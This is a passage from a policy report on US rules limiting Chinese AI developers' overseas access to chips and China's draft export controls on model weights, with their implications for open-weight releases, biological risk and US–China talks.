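Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit may apply to continue. In guidance of 1 December, BIS gave them until 17 February 2027 to get permission and said it would decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). How much computing power the Chinese companies lose therefore depends on decisions BIS has not yet made.

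### Doubts about the rule's legality and enforcement

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act without first asking for public comments. The act clearly covers shipments of chips. It is less clear that it covers renting out their computing power, because only data crosses a border. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A company that sued could use BIS's earlier advice and its support for the bill against the government.

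BIS now claims that its rules have prohibited these rentals since October 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deals contestable. The statements may still deter new rentals, since data-centre operators who fear punishment for old contracts will be slower to sign new ones.

Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are already looking at data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Its industry sources consider this risky and doubt that it would yield enough chips in one place to train a new model. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports an exemption for the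 systems of online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba and ByteDance both run such systems and train language models, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were being used for.

The politics could also change. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. In January, BIS had been loosening its policy on chip sales to China.

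### Has it delayed new models?

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. The chip rule is unlikely to be the reason, because it came into force only on 19 November and existing services have until February to get a licence. One of the two people attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, much smaller model.

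Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to one anonymous person who knows its operations. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With a gap that long, K4 might appear around the middle of 2027 instead of early 2027, a delay of perhaps six months. BIS may not choose to cut off all of that computing power.

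The rule has had some early effects on business. The Business Times, citing The Information, reported that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, but the account does not establish that the rule was the reason. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. Bankers are reconsidering a loan for chips that a Singapore company planned to rent to ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times.

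The rule would affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people cited by the Hindustan Times. If that succeeds, DeepSeek could be both the strongest remaining open-weight developer and the one the rule affects least. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China's industry may become less vulnerable to such restrictions over time.

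Companies' own defences against distillation may be slowing Chinese developers sooner than the government's rule. According to Zhou, Anthropic says it has cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders can extract. But a source told Reuters that Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, so one company's defences partly shift distillation to its competitors' models.

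### When American hosts drop a model

Suppose a liability order leads every American host to drop Kimi K3. Take an airline that uses the model for customer service and buys 2 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month. At the usual price of $3 and $15 per million, it pays

2,000 × $3 + 200 × $15 = $9,000 a month.

The airline could run the weights itself on rented chips, if the order allowed that. This would cost about $46,000 a month at the earlier price of $64 an hour for 32 H100s, plus wages for staff to maintain the system. It could also use a foreign host, but that would mean sending passengers' messages abroad. It would most likely move to Amazon's Ergo or a closed American model, test the new system and accept some disruption. A company with ten times the traffic might find self-hosting worthwhile, so the order would push smaller users away from Kimi more effectively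 than large ones.

An attacker who wants the model for only three days could rent the same machines for about $4,600. Removing the files from Hugging Face would still leave an easy source, because Alibaba runs a public library of models in China called ModelScope. A cloud company that rents out bare machines often does not know which model its customer is running. The attacker could also buy access from a host in another country.

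The order would inconvenience some attackers, especially those without the skill to set up a large model. But it would also push them off hosts that keep logs, can filter requests and must answer American court orders. If they moved to a foreign host that did none of this, investigators would know less about them. The order would therefore do little to lower the chance that a biological attack succeeds, and could make attempts harder to detect. It would do much more to reduce American airlines' dependence on Chinese suppliers.

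### Whether lost customers would change a developer's mind

Losing American customers reduces a Chinese developer's income, but it stops publication only if it makes publishing less attractive than keeping the weights private. Publishing earns the developer fees from American hosts (F), but it gives up the extra amount Americans would pay for the developer's own service if the weights were private (D).

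An order that drives away American hosts removes F but not D. This makes publication less attractive, most of all for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 licence lets it charge large hosts. DeepSeek charges hosts nothing, so its F is zero and the order gives it no financial reason to change. D is probably small for both companies, since many Americans distrust a Chinese company's servers.

A ban on all American use would remove both F and D. Publication would become slightly more attractive to DeepSeek, because it could no longer lose American sales by giving the weights away. Neither company has published figures for F or D, and Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether Chinese developers' business models for open weights will last. If Moonshot depended heavily on American hosting fees, losing them might matter a great deal. It could still collect fees from hosts in Europe and Asia, and its reputation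 with engineers and investors would not depend on American customers.

### Whether pressure could backfire

The chip rule could give Chinese companies more reason to publish their models. It limits the computing power they can rent abroad, both for training and for serving customers, which would worsen the shortage that may already encourage open release. The rule does not appear to stop an American or European host from running Kimi for its own customers, so Moonshot could respond by publishing fewer flagship models and relying more on other companies to host each one.

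A company might instead keep its models private. If it can afford only one large training run a year, it has more to lose from giving the result away, and it might withhold the model for some months to recover the cost, as Alibaba has done with its newest flagship. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the company has enough chips to sell access to the model on its own. Z.ai's example points towards continued publication, though it comes from a period when the company could still rent chips abroad.

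These measures can weaken a Chinese developer, but it could not escape any of them by withholding its weights. The chip rule applies equally to ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, and the panel approved DeepSeek's listing over its alleged military ties. Moonshot would face the same restrictions if it stopped publishing its weights.

BIS could create such a reward through its licences. For instance, it might approve a data centre's contract with Moonshot on condition that outside testers examine the next model before Moonshot releases the weights. The condition would directly affect Moonshot's decision about release, and BIS could withdraw the licence if Moonshot broke it. But this arrangement would give Chinese companies the computing power that the rule was written to deny them, and it would work only while they wanted American chips more than the freedom to publish.

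## Whether Beijing will restrict open-weight release

China's government can order Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba not to publish a model, which no American agency can do. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes export controls on 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, including the weights of very large or highly ranked models. MOFCOM also promised to make open-source releases easy, so it is unclear whether Beijing is preparing to restrict such releases.

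The ministries want to add the technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. CSET explains that companies may not export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, while other laws govern how they can get permission to export a restricted one. The draft has six prohibitions and 17 restrictions in AI.

Beijing could stop an individual release even without the new catalogue. The Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM, with State Council approval, temporarily ban or restrict exports of a technology that is not in the catalogue, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. The announcement is therefore mainly evidence of how Beijing intends to use powers it already has.

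### The draft and the registration duty

The proposed controls have no legal force yet. The public could comment on them until 15 November, according to the announcement's text on ITHome.

The duty to register exports, however, began on 16 October and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can require registration in other cases. The company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the export's value. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

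The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), describes registration, which is not a licence, as a way for the ministry to learn what companies are exporting and guard against risks. ChinaTalk, in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), finds no precedent for a registration requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

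ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign ownership with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. A Chinese developer that moved its headquarters abroad would probably still be subject to the new rules.

China does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December 2026. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still described the controls as a draft. This is weak evidence, because the article reads as if the comment period were still open and so may have been written before it was posted.

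Earlier revisions took between six months and a year to go from draft to final. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a draft of 2 January 2025 that took effect that July. According to the law firm Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024), a draft from late 2022 became final on 21 December 2023. If the ministries work at a similar pace, the AI controls would take effect between about the end of April and the autumn of 2027.

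The final version may also be milder than the draft. Han Kun reports that in 2023 the ministries narrowed or clarified several proposed entries on advanced technology after comments from industry. The catalogue shrank from 164 entries to 134.

### The three tests for a model's weights

The main restriction covers the "core technology" of a large AI model, which includes its weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which is enough:

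1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights).
3. The model ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which a model's size or ranking matters only if the model was also trained on "important data". Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the training data as a separate ground for control. Their reading is probably right, since the firms describe the entries one by one.

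Moonshot's Kimi K3 passes the size test easily with its 2.8 trillion weights. It probably also met the ranking test at its release, when it came third on Artificial Analysis's general index. But it is almost certainly below the computing threshold. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight for each token, Moonshot would have needed

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

of training text, about ten times the amount that would bring the model under the EU's rules on systemic risk. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, says the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese companies are short of chips, so size and ranking will matter much more than computing power for now.

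Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a smaller model with 753 billion weights, is below both numerical thresholds. Whether it would have needed a licence depends on the ranking test, which is very broad. ChinaTalk reports that the draft allows for rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency "or others", and does not name an official ranking. A Z.ai model was among the five most used on OpenRouter in the week of Kimi K3's launch. Popularity alone could bring a cheap, medium-sized model under the controls if MOFCOM accepts OpenRouter's figures, and an unusually good safety score could also do so.

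ChinaTalk expects developers to try to avoid the size test by designing models just below 2 trillion parameters or by releasing larger ones before the rule is final. It counted only four Chinese models above the limit since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The number will probably grow, because Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A company could also keep its largest model closed and publish a smaller version, as Alibaba has often done.

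### Training data and hacking tools

A smaller, lower-ranked model could still fall under the controls because of its training data. Under the draft, companies could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive official category, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". The Straits Times describes important data as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to Mondaq, officials have defined this category in detail for only some industries, with the car industry furthest ahead.

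The restriction can apply even if the data never leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data at home and then sends only the weights to a foreign customer.

Important data has two exceptions. One covers data that the public can legally obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. The developer must also show that the data did not substantially improve its ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, that it took security precautions, and that the model does not reproduce the data. If officials measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 16 trillion tokens could include up to 16 billion tokens of important data. A model that qualifies for an exception is still subject to the other tests, so Kimi K3's size would still count.

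The draft also prohibits exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and evades detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that helps people find software flaws would be restricted if it meets specified benchmarks, so exporting it would need a licence. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so if officials decided that a new model met the definition of a prohibited hacking tool, its developer could not publish it at all. This gives companies such as Moonshot and Tencent a reason to limit their models' hacking skills before release.

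### Access through an API, and other ways of selling a model

Whether a model needs a licence can depend on how a foreign customer receives it. In the Q&A it published with the announcement, reproduced on ITHome, MOFCOM says the main issue is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Giving a customer API access does not transfer the model's weights.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
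|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, an app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs it in the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Probably an export, with an automatic licence |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer or host | An export that normally needs an ordinary licence |
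| Supplies weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Under the draft, selling access to a closed model is therefore the easiest option, since it needs no licence. A company already unsure whether to publish a flagship model would have one more reason to keep it closed. But the draft treats publication more leniently than a private sale of weights, which suggests that its drafters want to protect open source.

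### Is a first publication an export?

MOFCOM promised that the controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper. It also promised that when a company exports AI technology by open-sourcing it, the export qualifies for an automatic licence or similar help, and in most cases the company can go ahead as soon as it has filed the paperwork.

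Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, so they are in the public domain and anyone may keep sharing them. Its unpublished training code is not in the public domain. Large new models that have not yet been released are a harder case. The more natural reading is that the first publication of a model that meets one of the tests is an export and needs a licence, which the developer should normally get at once. A developer might argue that publication itself puts the model in the public domain, so that it never needs a licence, but then the promise of automatic licences for open-source releases would be unnecessary.

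Companies' actions since October support this reading. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process and then open-sourced and licensed technology abroad. They did so within a week of the announcement. Exporters also have to describe any export made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

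These are signs of how officials understand the interim duty, but they don't settle what the final catalogue will require. The announcement doesn't list publication among the cases for registration, although an open-source licence arguably allows people abroad to use the technology. Akin considers the scope of registration unsettled.

The ordinary application procedure would suit an open release badly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that a company must apply before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and local officials have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, the company must apply again, and MOFCOM has another 15 business days. A developer that puts its weights on Hugging Face has no buyer to negotiate with and no contract to submit. The two reviews could also take 45 business days, or about 63 calendar days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the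 closed models when Moonshot published it, so a delay of that length would have roughly doubled its lag.

A truly automatic licence would barely delay the developer. MOFCOM would still learn about each important release in advance and could object to one it considered dangerous. It could also tighten the system later by withdrawing the automatic licence for some models, without creating a new kind of control. Akin notes that officials have not released all the details of these licences, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the proposed arrangements as exemptions already in force.

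### Official signals before and after October

Officials began drafting the revision in the first half of 2026, according to the state-media account. Mondaq reports that in July regulators were discussing "tiered" export controls with the main AI companies, covering both weights sent abroad and core training data. So when President Xi praised open source at that month's World AI Conference, his government was already working on controls. His speech is evidence that Beijing wanted open-source AI to continue, but not that it meant to leave every release unrestricted.

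The companies seem to have had some influence on the draft. MOFCOM says it consulted major companies before publishing it. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, quoted in the state-media account, compared the draft with a version from several months earlier. They found that officials had adjusted the technical limits as the industry developed and had adopted several of the companies' suggestions.

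On 4 November, 19 days after the registration duty began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model had just scored higher than any other on one of Artificial Analysis's programming benchmarks, so it probably met the ranking test. Whatever paperwork the new system required, it did not prevent the release of the world's strongest downloadable model. That release is better evidence than the account in state media, which had an obvious interest in reassuring companies.

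Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest flagship is weak evidence of government pressure. Alibaba had kept large models closed long before officials began drafting rules, and the reported internal dispute over API revenue could explain the decision by itself. The prospect of licences may have strengthened management's case for keeping models closed, particularly those above 2 trillion weights, but there is no direct evidence that Beijing asked Alibaba to withhold anything.

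A fall in the number of releases during 2027 would also be hard to interpret, because the American chip rule could delay new flagship models, as VOA reports. If Beijing were the cause, several companies would probably stop publishing weights at about the same time, including DeepSeek, which has less commercial reason to stop. The clearest sign of a government restriction would be a refused licence for an open release. If the cause were commercial, the companies best able to sell access to their own models would probably stop first.

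### A crackdown, tiers or gradual limits

MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say the revision will prevent the loss of core technology without impeding international exchange. The article makes a similar argument, pointing out that MOFCOM gave much more detail about what it would leave alone than about what it would control.

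Others see more in it. Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura told The Straits Times that it is "more than routine maintenance" and shows Beijing protecting industries in which China has a growing advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), sees it as a response to Western governments' demands for control over their own technology. ChinaTalk notes that Beijing has in recent years used the catalogue mainly for technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing and battery materials. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. On these accounts, Beijing may want to be able to withhold models in a future dispute even if it has no plan to do so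 now.

Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing is moving towards tiered governance of open-weight models, and the draft fits that description well. It would leave most models free to export, require a licence for the largest and best, and forbid the export of a few technologies. Licences for open releases would usually be automatic. This would let Beijing keep the influence it gains from open models while holding back particular ones.

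Kotasthane and colleagues of the Takshashila Institution expect gradual restrictions from late 2028. Since they wrote in August, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4 have brought one of their conditions, strong open models from other countries, closer to being met. Another condition is foreign dependence on Chinese cloud services. This may grow because the exclusion of API access lets companies sell those services abroad without a licence, but foreign customers' distrust is still a large obstacle.

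The draft arrived two years before the date Kotasthane and colleagues forecast, but it does not yet amount to the restrictions they predicted. A licence requirement changes little if developers can get the licence on request. The forecast would come true early if MOFCOM began refusing licences or limited them to smaller models.

Beijing seems unlikely to impose a general ban on publishing weights in the next year. Officials gave open source special treatment in the draft, and the leading companies kept publishing after it appeared. Beijing is more likely to prevent or delay particular releases, especially of models that are unusually good at hacking or contain sensitive Chinese data. These forecasts could change quickly if relations with the United States worsened or a Chinese model caused a serious incident.

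### What the proposals mean for biological risk

Chinese authorities have recognised the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons. A national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk of AI, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. But it is only guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

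The biomedical entries in Announcement No. 48 would ban exports of two methods of changing pathogens, according to Akin. One is "gain-of-function" genetic modification, which gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. The other is directed serial passage, in which researchers grow a microbe repeatedly in animals or cells and select for a particular trait. MOFCOM says these techniques directly affect human health and national biosecurity. MOFCOM's promise to exempt technology already in the public domain appears in the section on AI, so it may not apply to these techniques.

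None of the tests for AI models measures how much a model could help someone with biology. A model with 500 billion weights and no top-ten ranking could give excellent advice on making a virus, yet its developer would need a licence only if it had been trained on sensitive data. The developer of a much larger model would need one even if the model contained almost no information about viruses. Officials might argue that releasing a model able to teach gain-of-function methods counts as exporting a prohibited technique, but nothing MOFCOM has said about the draft suggests it intends this.

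The draft covers cyberattacks in much more depth than biological ones. MOFCOM says it is concerned that attackers could use malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, targets that matter to any state. Biological misuse may come to matter as much to Beijing, and the licensing system could cover it. MOFCOM could, for instance, require the results of a biological test before granting an automatic licence for a large open model. To cover small models as well, it would have to add a criterion based on biological ability.

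MOFCOM also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new body based in Shanghai. That makes sense as diplomacy but offers little protection against a pandemic, because anyone can copy weights across borders.

### Talks with the United States

KSAT reports that the draft appeared while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The American government had announced the notification system and a regular AI dialogue on 25 September, after President Trump's summit with Xi, and the next exchange in the dialogue was due by November, according to Axios.

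An incident channel would help after something had gone wrong, but it would not commit either government to withhold a model. An agreement on open weights would have to go well beyond that. In its answers on the draft, MOFCOM says China wants to work with other countries to address the spread of dangerous AI technology and loss of control, provided they treat each other as equals. Amodei and other Americans have raised some of the same concerns about powerful models, so there is some common ground to build on.

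The two governments could agree to test their companies' largest open models for help with biological weapons and to withhold any that fail. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, more so than with many other promises about AI, because anyone can see published weights. If Moonshot released a model without a test, American officials would know the same day. Secret training of a dangerous model would be harder to detect, but that is a separate problem from open release.

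The main obstacle to an agreement is that each government would have to restrict its own companies. The American review of new models is voluntary and leaves out open ones, so Washington would be asking Beijing for a rule it has not imposed on Amazon or Meta. Beijing would have to accept limits on models that bring it influence abroad, while American chip controls continued to hold its companies back. Each would also worry that the other could use a biology test to learn about its best models or delay them.

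Cooperation on screening DNA orders may be easier. Because so many suppliers are in China, common rules would close many of the gaps an attacker could use, and neither country would have to give up an open model. Such an agreement would not settle whether to release future models, but it would reduce the harm if both governments kept allowing their release.
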